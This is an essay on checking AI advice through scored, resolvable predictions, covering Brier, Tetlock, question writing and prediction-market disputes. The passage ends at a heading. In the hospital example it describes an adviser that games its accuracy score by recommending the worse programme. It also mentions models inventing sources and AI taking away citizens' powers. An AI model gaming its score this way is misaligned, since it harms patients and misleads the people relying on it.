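# Checking AI advice by the predictions it makes

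## What it means to check advice by its predictions

Checking advice by its predictions means judging an adviser, human or machine, by how well it foresees events. The adviser gives probabilities for events that anyone can observe later, and once the outcomes are known, a fixed rule scores each probability against what happened. Weather forecasters have worked roughly like this since the middle of the twentieth century, and political scientists and intelligence agencies adopted the practice later. It now interests people who study artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems give more and more advice whose quality nobody can establish when it is given.

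Much of what AI systems produce does not have this problem. A mathematical proof in a formal language either passes a proof-checking program or fails. A computer program runs, and its tests pass or fail. In both cases checking costs far less than doing the work, so it hardly matters how the system got there. (Even here there are limits. Tests cover the cases somebody thought to try, and reveal little about whether other programmers will be able to maintain the code in five years.)

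When a hospital asks which treatment programme to buy, or a ministry asks whether to raise a tax, the advice comes as an argument. The argument may be fluent and well sourced and still wrong, and a reader who could reliably tell the difference would have had little need to ask. Later events don't always settle the matter either. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked on this problem for decades, discusses it in the first chapter of his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, which Barnes & Noble excerpts as *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*. He points out that disputes over trade or arms control rest partly on claims about what would have happened under another policy and partly on moral claims, and that trade figures and missile counts can't refute either kind. He gives the example of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. When the predicted weapons of mass destruction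 failed to turn up, some supporters of the war replied that searchers would still find them, others that the weapons had gone to Syria, and others that overestimating the danger had been the right mistake. Any of these replies might have been sound, but nobody had committed beforehand to what would count as being wrong.

### Why AI makes the problem more pressing

People could respond by refusing to take AI advice they cannot check. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a February 2026 essay from an organisation that works on AI safety, gives reasons to doubt that this will last. As AI systems improve, avoiding deference to them becomes less competitive, because human review is slow and rivals will skip it. The essay deals with an extreme case, in which developers leave to AI systems nearly all the work of making later AI systems safe, including the strategic choices,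 but its reasoning about checking applies more widely. For some long projects, verifying the result is not much easier than producing it, because a reviewer may need months or years to absorb the context on which the conclusions depend. In conceptual and philosophical work, extra effort may not lead to an accurate verdict. And if developers adjust a system until human judges approve of its answers, the system may end up imitating human judgement, including its mistakes. These problems arise even if no system deceives people on purpose.

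Commercial pressure will probably not close the gap. Companies have strong reasons to fix faults that show up quickly, in short tasks whose results customers can verify. Faults that surface only in long, hard-to-check work get less attention, so a system's strategic advice could lag well behind its programming without anybody noticing. The essay suggests forecasting as a test because it is one of the few tasks where people can verify the answers and where good answers take some of the same abilities as good strategy.

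Governments and companies would have wanted to avoid many of their worst decisions if they had understood the risks better, so an AI adviser that improved their understanding would be very valuable. But advice can be persuasive without being true. A decision-maker that can't reliably tell the difference will also choose its advisers badly, which leaves it less able to choose well the next time.

Human consultants and columnists are no easier to check than AI systems, and they can't be tested as extensively. Few prominent people would agree to answer a thousand forecasting questions in public, but anyone with access to an AI system can ask it that many in an afternoon.

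### From a recommendation to a track record

Suppose a hospital group must choose between two blood-pressure programmes, A and B, for 10,000 patients. It asks an AI system which to adopt, and the system recommends A. The group can't check this recommendation against what happens, because however many patients have strokes under A, the number under B might have been higher or lower. So the group picks an event that matters to it, fewer than 320 strokes among these patients within five years, and asks the system how likely that is under each programme. The system gives a probability of 60% if the group adopts A and 5% if it adopts B.

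The AI system is the *adviser* here and the hospital group is the *decision-maker*. A *prediction*, or forecast, is a stated probability that a specific event will happen by a specific date. "Programme A will improve outcomes" is not a prediction in this sense because it is consistent with any number of strokes.

*Resolution* is the ruling on whether a predicted event happened. The *resolution criteria* are the written rules and named sources that specify what to count and where to look. They matter because vague wording can make a forecast impossible to judge afterwards, as the funder Coefficient Giving notes in a discussion of old long-range forecasts. One 1980 forecast in its collection was that world population would grow 55%, from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000, which a resolver can check against published population figures.

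*Scoring* then measures the distance between the probability and the outcome, using a rule that everyone knows in advance. A forecaster who gave an event a 90% chance scores better than one who gave it 60% if it happens, and worse if it doesn't. This takes some getting used to, because people like to ask whether a forecast was right. Tetlock said in the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that being right or wrong is a matter of degree.

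A single score is weak evidence. If the group adopts A and counts 300 strokes, the adviser's 60% looks respectable, but an uninformed adviser that gave 50% would look nearly as good. A decision-maker therefore needs the adviser's *track record*, the set of all its resolved predictions with their scores, because any adviser that can drop its misses will look impressive. With enough entries, the decision-maker can check whether events the adviser gave 60% happened about 60% of the time, a property called *calibration*, and whether the adviser did better than a crude rule such as "next year will be like last year".

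The record measures the quality of the forecasts and supports the recommendation only indirectly. If the group trusts the 60% and the 5% and wants fewer strokes, it has a reason to choose A that doesn't depend on how eloquently someone argues for A. Cost and side effects would need their own predictions.

Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner proposed much the same for public policy in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011). Advocates on each side of a debate would specify in advance the outcomes they expected, the evidence that would settle the question, and the conditions under which they would agree to say "I was wrong". Gardner and Tetlock thought the arbiter would be the hard part, because its rulings would have to look fair even to partisans certain the other side was mistaken.

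### From rain to politics

Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century over how to grade forecasts when Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed a method for forecasts stated as probabilities, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). He worried that grading may lead forecasters to start "hedging" or "playing the system", issuing the forecast that will score best instead of the one they believe. Under his method, forecasters state the chance of rain as a number, and their score is the average squared gap between those numbers and what happened. A forecaster who thinks the chance is 30% can expect the best score by saying 30%, and one who announces only certainties without the skill to justify them can expect a worse score.

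Brier worked through ten actual forecasts, which scored 0.19 on his scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). It had rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart could have done no better than to say 30% every time, which scores 0.42. The difference between the two scores is evidence of skill, and nearly every serious evaluation since has included some comparison of this kind. In a longer series of 85 forecasts, rain fell only about half the time when the forecast gave it a chance of 80% or more. Brier reported that some of the early criticism of his score came from forecasters who were disillusioned to find how seldom they could predict rain with much confidence.

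A rain forecast can be checked within hours. Gardner and Tetlock, in their Cato Unbound essay, rank weather forecasters among the best-calibrated professionals studied, and link this to the forecasters' habit of making explicit predictions and revising them after clear, prompt feedback. They also describe a case in which nobody acted on the feedback. During the Second World War, the future Nobel laureate Kenneth Arrow, then a young statistician, found that the army's month-ahead weather forecasts were worthless. He was told that the commanding general knew this but needed them "for planning purposes".

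Tetlock applied scoring to a field where feedback is slow and disputed. Starting in the mid-1980s, he spent some twenty years collecting forecasts from 284 people whose work involved political or economic prediction, among them economists, political scientists, journalists and intelligence analysts. According to Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or strengthening it at the next election, and participants spread ten points across them according to how likely each seemed. Most questions had a horizon of one, three or five years. The Long Now Foundation (2007) puts the total at 28,000 forecasts and WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* puts it at more than 82,000, most likely because the larger figure counts each of the three probabilities separately.

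The average expert did slightly better than someone who gave every outcome an equal chance, and slightly worse than a simple rule that extended recent trends. Formal statistical models beat everybody. Experts were also overconfident. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that events to which they gave a 90% chance happened about 70% of the time. Specialists forecasting in their own field struggled to beat experts from other fields. Style of thinking did separate better forecasters from worse ones. People who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them a little ("foxes") did better than people who applied one big idea everywhere ("hedgehogs").

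*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) says outright that the study did not show experts to be "no better than dart-throwing chimpanzees", though readers often summarize it that way. As Collins notes, a group of Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts, and the design favored random guessing because the questions were hard and the three options left out the absurd answers that any expert would reject. The participants may also have answered off the top of their heads, with no reputation at stake. The experts' poor showing against trend-following is harder to excuse. A hospital group or a ministry can easily extend a trend itself, so an adviser that cannot beat the trend adds little as a forecaster.

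For anyone deciding whom to trust, the more useful lesson may be that the usual signs of expertise were poor guides to accuracy. Years of experience made no visible difference, and confidence often went with worse forecasts. The experts' accounts of their own records were also unreliable, since many remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had. When their forecasts were wrong, they said they had almost been right or had erred on the safe side. Tetlock adjusted the scores to give credit for these defences, and the gap between hedgehogs and foxes remained.

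IARPA, a US government agency that funds research for the intelligence services, took notice of the results. According to The Atlantic's *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), it launched a four-year forecasting tournament in 2011 with five competing research teams. Tetlock's team found a small group of people who forecast consistently accurately, and called them superforecasters. In a class that Edge published (2015), he said that they forecast events 400 days ahead about as accurately as ordinary participants forecast events 80 days ahead. So some people are better forecasters than others, and scoring their forecasts can identify them. Tetlock was much more pessimistic about questions five years out. He had found it very hard for anyone to do appreciably better than chance on these, and those who did still did not beat simple extrapolation.

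### What the hospital group is up against

The hospital group is looking five years ahead. The number of strokes among 10,000 patients is more regular than election results, so Tetlock's pessimism may not fully apply, and his own later work suggests the same for things that change slowly. Tetlock and colleagues studied forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead, and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. Even so, the group has to choose now. By the time it can score the 60%, it will have paid for the programme, and the AI system that gave the advice will probably be long out of use.

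The event is also weak evidence, because chance alone will typically move a count of 320 strokes, about one patient in thirty, up or down by about 18. If the final figure were 310 or 330, the group would not know whether programme A had worked as the adviser expected or had been lucky or unlucky.

The case for programme A depends on the gap between its 60% forecast and programme B's 5%. If the group follows the advice, it won't try B, so no event will test the 5%. Tetlock met the same problem in politics; the Long Now Foundation quotes him as saying that "there are no control groups in history".

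The stroke count is open to dispute. Someone has to decide whether a blockage that clears within an hour is a stroke, and whether to count a patient who moves away in the second year and has a stroke in another city. These choices would not matter if the count were 290, but at 318 they decide the outcome, and the people making them may well be the people who chose programme A.

The last difficulty is about incentives. Suppose the group, or the company that built the adviser, rewards it for accurate predictions about whichever programme the group adopts. The adviser gives A a 60% chance of meeting the target and B only a 5% chance, so B's result is much easier to predict. An adviser that maximised only its score would therefore recommend B and correctly predict that it would probably miss the target, even though more patients would have strokes. Brier could promise that honest forecasts would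 earn the best scores on average because his forecasters had no influence over the rain. The hospital's adviser influences which programme the patients get, and therefore the outcome it is scored on.

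## Writing the predictions a recommendation implies

The hospital group's stroke prediction could be scored as written because it gave an event, a number, a deadline and a probability under each programme. Advice seldom includes all of these. The adviser is more likely to write something like: "Adopt programme A. Trials support it better than B, and patients tend to stay on it. It costs more, and its stronger drugs make some patients dizzy, but the benefit justifies this." Someone has to turn this into predictions before the group decides.

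### Separating forecasts from values

The group first sorts the recommendation's claims. "Trials support it better" is about studies that already exist, so the group can check it now. "Patients tend to stay on it" and the unstated claim that A will prevent more strokes are about the future. "The benefit justifies this" is a judgment about how many prevented strokes are worth a given number of falls and amount of money, and no event could show it to be false.

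The idea that an adviser should supply forecasts and leave the judgments to others is older than AI. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid value judgments. Evidence never settles a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses at all. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A probability of safety high enough for a vet to inoculate a pet monkey may be too low for a physician to inoculate a child, so no single verdict on the batch can suit both. If the scientist states only the probability, the vet and the physician can each decide based on how bad a mistake would be in their own case.

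Suppose the hospital's adviser expects about 35 fewer strokes under A than under B, but about 60 more falls that require a hospital stay. A group that thinks a stroke is twice as bad as such a fall will choose A. Another group can use the same forecasts and choose B if it counts the two as equally bad, perhaps because its patients are frailer and often can't return home after a fall.

Jeffrey admitted that his view needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence fixes a probability, and that nobody had one. Scoring makes this less of a problem, since a track record tests an adviser's probabilities whatever theory lies behind them. Rudner also objected that announcing a probability of 60% means accepting the hypothesis that 60% is the right figure. Jeffrey counted this as one of the most serious difficulties for his view. It also matters in practice, because the adviser has to stop researching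 at some point, and whether another week's work is worthwhile depends on how bad a mistake would be.

### From a claim to a question

The group then drops the claims that could not change its choice. If keeping patients on A matters only because that prevents strokes, a stroke prediction already covers it. Both suppliers have quoted a price, so the group doesn't need to forecast cost. The remaining claims are about strokes and falls.

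Each remaining claim needs an event, a threshold, a date and a source. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) includes the instructions that FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting tools, gives AI systems for writing forecasting questions. One of the resulting questions is whether the measles cases reported by the US Centers for Disease Control in 2025 will reach at least 2,000 by 31 December. The instructions call for a start date, an end date, a time zone and a definition of every ambiguous term. The source must be certain to exist when the question falls due, so an official monthly series will do, but a report that a consultancy might publish will not. Written this way, the hospital's claim becomes: "Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2031, the national stroke register will list fewer than 320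 strokes among the 10,000 patients on the enrolment list."

The adviser then gives a probability for the same event under every option, including the ones it advises against. The user manual for FutureSearch's *Decision* tool offers a usable template. The user enters one outcome question, a list of mutually exclusive alternatives, the rules for what counts, a date and some background. The tool researches the alternatives together, so that the gaps between its forecasts reflect the choice rather than differences between separate searches. The condition has to mean "if the group chooses A", which can differ from "if it turns out that the group chose A". An option that nobody lists gets no forecast, so the hospital group should probably add "keep the present treatment".

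Last, the group records everything, with the date, before it decides. GiveWell (2024), a charity evaluator, publishes forecasts about the grants it recommends, such as whether data on how many people use chlorinated water will match its expectations. The hospital's record might begin like this, leaving out the present treatment for brevity:

| Event | Source | Under A | Under B |
|---|---|---|---|
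| Fewer than 320 strokes in five years | National stroke register | 60% | 5% |
| More than 500 hospital stays after a fall in five years | Hospital admission records | 80% | 3% |
| Average blood pressure lower after one year than at the start | Clinic records | 96% | 95% |

### Which predictions are worth having

The blood-pressure row does not help in choosing a programme, because the adviser expects the same fall in blood pressure from either one. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide to another of its tools, treats two nearly identical answers as a finding, because they mean that the condition does not bear on the outcome.

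The group will see results under only one programme, so it can test the adviser by comparing its predictions with a rival's. Suppose a rival adviser recommends B, claiming that A costs more and prevents no more strokes, and gives "fewer than 320 strokes" a 5% chance under either programme. The group adopts A, and the register lists 310 strokes. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability that one adviser gave to what happened, divided by the probability that the other gave it. Here it is the first adviser's 60% divided by the rival's 5%, or 12. If the group began by thinking the two advisers equally likely to be right, it should now put the odds at 12 to 1 in favour of the first, a probability of about 92%. If the register had listed 335 strokes instead, the ratio would be 40% divided by 95%, or about 0.42, and the first adviser's probability of being right would fall from 50% to about 30%.

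The rival also predicts that A lowers blood pressure, and gives this a probability of 95%, compared with the first adviser's 96%. If blood pressure does fall, the ratio is 1.01, so the group learns almost nothing about which adviser to believe, though the hospital's annual report may still present the result as a success for programme A. With more predictions like this one, the adviser would build up a record of accurate forecasts, but the group would still learn almost nothing about its advice on strokes.

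The threshold matters too. If chance were the only source of uncertainty, a 60% forecast would fit an adviser who expects about 315 strokes under A, and a 5% forecast would fit a rival who expects about 350. Predicting "fewer than 400" would be useless, since both would be nearly certain of it. For "fewer than 330", the first adviser would say about 79% and the rival about 14%. Success would then be weaker evidence for the first adviser than before, with a likelihood ratio of about 5.6, but failure would be stronger evidence against it, with a ratio of about 0.24. On balance, the group would be more likely to end up believing the right adviser. It could also avoid picking a threshold by asking both advisers to forecast the count itself.

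How strongly an event supports the adviser depends on the rival view it is compared with. If the rival thinks A is only slightly worse than the adviser claims, and gives the 320 target a 50% chance, success has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. So before choosing events, the group should find the best case for B and the point on which it differs from the adviser's case.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to set up, tried something similar on a much larger question. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and then which earlier events would change that figure. Question writers turned the answers into 75 questions. The researchers scored each question by its *value of information*, which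 combines how far an answer would shift a forecaster's belief with how likely that answer is. A question about an event that would greatly shift the forecast but almost certainly won't happen therefore scores low.

Eight superforecasters then compared a subset of these questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions due by 2030, the ones from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. The sample was small, and the forecasters spent a minute or less on many of the forecasts. The study also measured only how much people expected to change their minds, and nobody yet knows whether they will. Still, the result fits the hospital example. People often pick a question because the event is important in itself, but knowing whether it happens may not help them make their decision.

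### What narrowing loses

Some claims people care about most have no natural threshold. Bosse and colleagues advise replacing such a claim with a specific indicator. Instead of asking whether China and Taiwan will go to war, one might ask whether either will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. "Missile" is much easier to define than "war", but this indicator would miss a naval blockade that cut off Taiwan's food and fuel, or troops landing on an outlying island, and would count a dozen missiles followed by a ceasefire the next morning.

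McCaslin and colleagues had their writers draft several versions of each question and look for cases where it would resolve "yes" although the feared thing had not happened, or "no" although it had. One worry from the interviews was that AI systems might take away people's ordinary powers as citizens. The resulting question has a long list of triggers, including AI systems freezing assets that affect at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, or preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. A long list covers more of what the expert meant, but it is harder for a forecaster to keep in mind, and a system that shut out 4% of voters would still not set off the election trigger.

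The writers at the Forecasting Research Institute tried to keep as much of the original meaning as they could while making the question resolvable. Bosse and colleagues instead told their AI agents that faithfulness to the original question was desirable but less important than quality, and that they should move numerical thresholds to make the outcome more uncertain. Putting quality first makes sense for a forecasting contest, where a question with an obvious answer is a waste, but it seems wrong for advice, because the group could end up with an excellent question about something it doesn't care about.

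The hospital's adviser promised a "benefit" to patients, but the stroke question covers only part of it. It leaves out heart attacks and the daily tiredness that some blood-pressure drugs cause. Asking several questions can cover more of the benefit. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* describes a proposal by Tetlock and Peter Scoblic to write clusters of questions that together give early signs of which of several imagined futures is arriving. Somebody must then decide how much each question in the cluster counts. It also helps to store the original sentence next to the question, so that whoever reads the result in five years can see what claim the number was meant to measure.

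### Letting AI systems write the questions

This is slow work for people. The 75 questions about AI risk took more than 20 interviews and a team of writers. To produce a large set of questions for comparing AI forecasters, Bosse and colleagues used AI agents, which are language models that search the web and carry out a task in several steps. They started from 2,500 "seeds", texts that suggest a subject. 1,800 were news articles found through GDELT, a project that collects reports of events around the world, and 200 came from another news archive, Media Cloud. The other 500 were explanations of revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500 share index.

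For each seed, an agent researched the subject and proposed between one and seven rough questions. The research was needed because, in earlier trials without it, models had invented sources and asked whether a space mission would launch by a certain date even though the organisers had already postponed it. A second agent rewrote each rough question with definitions, dates and sources, which produced 14,073 drafts. Four more agents then checked every draft. The first judged whether extra research would lead to a better forecast, and the second whether the wording left room for dispute. Both graded from "bad" to "great" and passed only "great". The third judged whether an AI agent would be able to find the answer, and passed only questions it rated "very certainly yes". The fourth made a quick forecast to catch questions with obvious answers, but it found so few that the researchers kept them.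 After they removed duplicates, 1,499 questions were left, about one draft in nine.

After the deadlines had passed, an expert checked 100 of these questions, chosen at random, and found three that could not be fairly resolved. From this, the researchers estimate that about 96% of the full set were sound. Outside forecasters rated 149 of the questions, accepting 75% and rejecting 17% as trivial or uninteresting and 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The 8% need not conflict with the 96% estimate, because a loosely worded question can still be resolved fairly unless the wording leaves unclear how to count what actually happened.

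The larger group of complaints was about questions that were clear but not worth asking, and an adviser's client should expect more of those. A pipeline that starts from the news has no recommendation to test, and Bosse and colleagues leave questions of the form "if policy X, then outcome Y?" to future work. *Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) comes closer to advice. Its pipeline, built on FutureSearch's tools, starts from documents such as research papers, extracts claims that events could refute, and has agents look for cases where the wording would fail. Six sources produced more than 300 drafts, of which 16 survived. The first filter ranks drafts by how uncertain the outcome is, whether data exist and how hard the forecast is. If nobody collects data on a document's central claim, that claim can drop out before the next filter, where importance is first assessed.

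### Forecasts in place of opinions

If AI systems can write and answer such questions at little expense, they could use forecasts to handle contested subjects. The blogger Scott Alexander proposed this in July 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Companies mostly train their systems to stay neutral on contested questions, and at worst, Alexander complains, a system works out the user's opinion from earlier chats and repeats it. He wants forecasts to serve as "the opinion layer of AI". If a user asked how to vote in a presidential election, the system would describe what it expects under a Vance administration and under a Newsom one, and leave the user to decide which is better. A user who asks whether to marry someone might let the system read the couple's messages, and learn that it puts the chance of divorce within five years at 85%.

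Alexander's reason is that people are handing more and more of their thinking to these systems, which will eventually need some way of forming opinions. If nobody plans for this, he expects them to take on the opinions of the companies that make them, the governments that regulate them, or whichever public can frighten the companies most. A method that has predicted best on resolved questions has a better claim to neutrality than any of these. This is Jeffrey's division of labour with the voter in place of the physician, except that the probabilities can now be tested, which Jeffrey had no way to do.

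It is weaker on how to choose which outcomes to forecast. No description of life under each president can include everything. An accurate forecast of growth and unemployment might favour one candidate, while equally accurate forecasts of carbon emissions or access to abortion might favour the other. An adviser could sway many votes through its choice of subjects, even if all its probabilities were good. The marriage example has a similar gap. The forecast drifts towards divorce because divorce, unlike happiness, leaves a dated public record. The 85% also covers only one of the options, so the user can't compare it with a forecast of life without the marriage.

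Alexander expects some systems to be biased by their makers, by governments or by the text they learn from, and he looks to prediction markets to correct this. A market can show whose probability is better, but only for a question somebody has asked. He also expects cheap AI labour to let anybody pose their own questions, which helps more. He paid about $8 for FutureSearch's system to estimate the chance that US respiratory infections will halve by 2040, and in five minutes it gave a figure of 7%. At that price, a voter who cares mostly about bus services can ask about them. Still, people often want advice because they don't know which questions to ask.

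Several professional bodies agreed on core sets of measurements for trials of rheumatoid arthritis treatments. According to *Psychometric properties of the single-item measure, severity of worst tiredness*, research with patients showed that these sets left out fatigue, sleep and general wellness. Patients rank fatigue as their most bothersome symptom after pain. *International Consortium for Health Outcome Measurement Set of Outcomes That Matter* reports the results of a later working group, which drew on 130 trial reports and 28 studies of patients' own accounts. The trials leaned towards clinical signs of disease, while the patients' accounts covered more of daily life, including psychological well-being and taking part in society. Even perfect predictions of every measurement in the original sets could therefore have missed much of what patients wanted from treatment.

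*Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, a summer 2026 post by a FutureSearch employee, is the closest thing to a trial of Alexander's proposal on real decisions. For each of 18 open funding requests, nearly all from AI safety projects, the company's AI forecaster estimated the probability of one outcome if a donor gave nothing, part of the sum or all of it. Donors want impact, which has no agreed measure, so the author substituted uptake, meaning whether a named outsider would take a costly and publicly documented step that relied on the project's work by the end of 2028. For ControlAI, a campaign group, the outcome was 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the United States signing its statements, and the probability rose from 39% with no donation to 70% with the full $1 million. For the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, the outcome was citations in two official proceedings,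 and the probability rose only from 78% to 81%, so a donor who cares about that outcome has little reason to give.

These gaps are useful, but they depend heavily on the definition of uptake. The author left out community resources and projects meant to raise public awareness because they did not fit it. The post warns that the order of the results does not reflect merit, since the outcomes differ in value, and that the forecaster paid too little attention to red flags that barely affected the chosen outcome. Donors can choose their own outcomes, but FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* explains that the company's app helps them frame the question around what the applicant is trying to achieve. This gives the applicant a large say in what will count as success.

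The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a proposal for forecasting in the US intelligence services, would have the officials who use the forecasts help write the questions. Similarly, the hospital group could ask patients and the doctors who will run the programme to name the outcomes they care about before the adviser gives any probabilities. The rival adviser could add events on which it expects A to do badly. The group would then notice, before paying for anything, if the first adviser's own list included strokes but not falls.

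## Deciding whether a prediction came true

Suppose that after the five years the national stroke register lists 318 strokes among the hospital group's patients. The prediction was "fewer than 320", so it seems to have come true. Then a clerk finds two strokes from the last days of December 2031 that were not yet in the register, which would bring the count to 320 and make the prediction false. A doctor replies that four of the 318 patients recovered within an hour and perhaps never had a stroke. The person, body or program that decides such cases is the *resolver*. The resolver can also choose *annulment*, which means withdrawing a question because no fair ruling is possible.

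### Who can rule

Whoever wrote the question can usually resolve it with the least effort, because they know what they meant and can often decide within minutes. In the hospital's case, though, the writer is either the adviser or the group that followed its advice, and both look good if the answer is "yes".

An official statistic costs the group almost nothing to use, and the people who compile it seldom care about the prediction. But they follow their own definitions and timetable, and they may stop publishing. Bosse and colleagues report that the expert found three FutureSearch questions impossible to resolve fairly, all because of missing data. A US government shutdown had halted data collection for one, and the permitted sources for the other two did not publish the required figures.

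A panel of experts can rule on cases that no statistic covers and explain its reasons, but it is slow and expensive. Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on future events, has its own staff decide most outcomes. They check outcomes against sources named in advance and pass ambiguous cases to a committee (Kota, 2026, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*). Customers know who is responsible, but they have to trust a single company.

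Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival, leaves contested cases to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token. The newest way to decide whether a prediction came true is to use an AI system that searches the web.

| Resolver | Cost and speed | Likely bias | When the wording is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question's author | Minutes | Often has a stake in the answer | Knows the intended meaning, but can bend it |
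| Official statistic | Almost free, often months late | Small, unless interested parties supply the data | Follows the agency's definitions, whatever the author meant |
| Expert panel | Costly, days or weeks | Professional ties, shared opinions | Can weigh the case and give reasons |
| Token holders | Hours if nobody objects, days if they vote | Voters may have bets; large holders dominate | Voters have a reason to follow the expected majority |
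| AI system | Cents and minutes | Copies of a model share mistakes | Tends to rule when it should annul |

Whether a prediction counts as true can depend on who decides. Polymarket and Kalshi both took bets on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at the Super Bowl, where she danced on stage. Polymarket decided that dancing was a performance, while Kalshi in effect gave refunds, according to Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026). A forecaster who had given her a 90% chance of performing would have scored well under Polymarket's decision and received no score under Kalshi's.

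### How Polymarket settles a bet

Polymarket's contracts pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Since 2022 Polymarket has relied on a separate system called UMA to establish outcomes. Once the outcome seems clear, anyone can propose "yes" or "no" and put up money as a bond. The proposal stands if nobody objects during a challenge period, which lasts two hours to two days according to Kota. An objector has to post a bond too. The Defiant, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that a proposal can face two challenges before the question goes to a vote.

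UMA's token holders then vote over two to four days, submitting sealed votes and later revealing them. The side with more tokens wins, however few people hold them. Losing voters forfeit some of their tokens to the winners.

This makes disputes and votes rare. According to Kota, about 1.5% of proposals are disputed. Polymarket told the Wall Street Journal that only 0.2% of its contracts reach a vote, according to a summary on the brokerage site Webull. The number of disputes is still large. By early June, Polymarket had logged more than 1,150 disputed markets in 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to the cryptocurrency investment firm Galaxy (2026).

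The penalty is meant to make people vote for the truth, and it works if each voter expects the others to do so. But it directly rewards guessing how other token holders will vote.

### The Iran peace contract

In June 2026 this process was used to decide whether the United States and Iran had made peace. Polymarket had listed contracts on whether the two countries would reach a "permanent peace deal" by various dates. By 15 June, the deadline of the most disputed contract, traders had bought and sold more than $345 million of these contracts, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026).

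Under the rules of Polymarket's Iran peace bet, an agreement had to state explicitly that hostilities "have ended or will permanently cease", or otherwise clearly signal a lasting end to them. It also had to be a signed treaty or have definitive public confirmation from both governments. The Next Web's *Polymarket’s $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* adds that the rules excluded statements of progress and any extension of the two-week ceasefire announced on 7 April.

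On Saturday 13 June Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, announced a deal for the "immediate and permanent termination of military operations on all fronts". The next day President Trump wrote that the deal was "now complete", and Iran's Supreme National Security Council later confirmed that the two countries had finalised a memorandum. Somebody proposed "yes" that Sunday night, and a challenge soon followed. Details that emerged on Monday showed that the deal was an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz for 60 days and left Iran's nuclear programme to further talks.

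Traders who had bet on "yes" pointed to the word "permanent" in the text and to the statements from both capitals. Those who had bet on "no" replied that the same text committed the two countries to reach a final agreement within 60 days, so the peace was unfinished. They also denied that either government had confirmed it properly. Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* reports that Trump signed only on 17 June, and that one losing bettor argued that Washington never officially confirmed the deal and that Tehran withdrew its confirmation before the deadline. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) quotes Trump telling journalists on 17 June, "If I don't like it, we'll go back to shooting at them."

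The "yes" side had a reasonable case on permanence. The rules were about what the agreement indicated, and a threat made two days after the deadline could not change the agreement's wording. The contract did not require the peace to last, although Ynetnews treats later attacks as proof that there was no peace. Confirmation is harder to judge because the published rules did not make clear whether a president's post on his own social network counts as a definitive statement by his government.

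By the morning of 17 June, more than 99% of the voting power had gone to "yes", and the contract settled that way. Omer Aganihu, who had lost about $2,300, analysed the vote. He found that 565 people had voted, that the largest holder had 16.7% of the votes, and that the seven largest, who all voted "yes", together had 50.3%. He also linked "yes" votes to at least three wallets that had bet on "yes". Losing bettors said that seven people had in effect decided who got a quarter of a billion dollars, and Calcalist's *Was the Iran deal real?* quotes one who planned to sue Polymarket. Polymarket did not reply to the bettors or to reporters.

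The figures support a weaker complaint. If the final tally was close to 99%, about 98% of the other tokens were also cast for "yes", and the result would have been the same without the seven. But this near-unanimity is weak evidence that "yes" was right, because voters had argued the case in a chatroom first and stood to lose tokens if they voted with the minority. Someone who privately favoured "no" but expected the large holders to choose "yes" had good reason to vote "yes" too.

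A more general problem is that some voters bet on the disputes they decide. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* reports a Wall Street Journal finding that in roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. One voter, known as Scout, told the Journal that he routinely bets on disputes he helps to decide. Trading continues while a dispute is open, so voters can bet on the ruling itself.

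A related Polymarket contract, on whether the deal would be physically signed by 30 June, had much tighter rules. According to the text on Struct (2026), a site that displays Polymarket's contracts, electronic signatures did not count, and authorised representatives of both governments had to sign the same document or equivalent ones. These rules leave less room to dispute the outcome, but a signature on paper is weak evidence of whether the fighting will stop.

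### The bitcoin sale that came to light a day late

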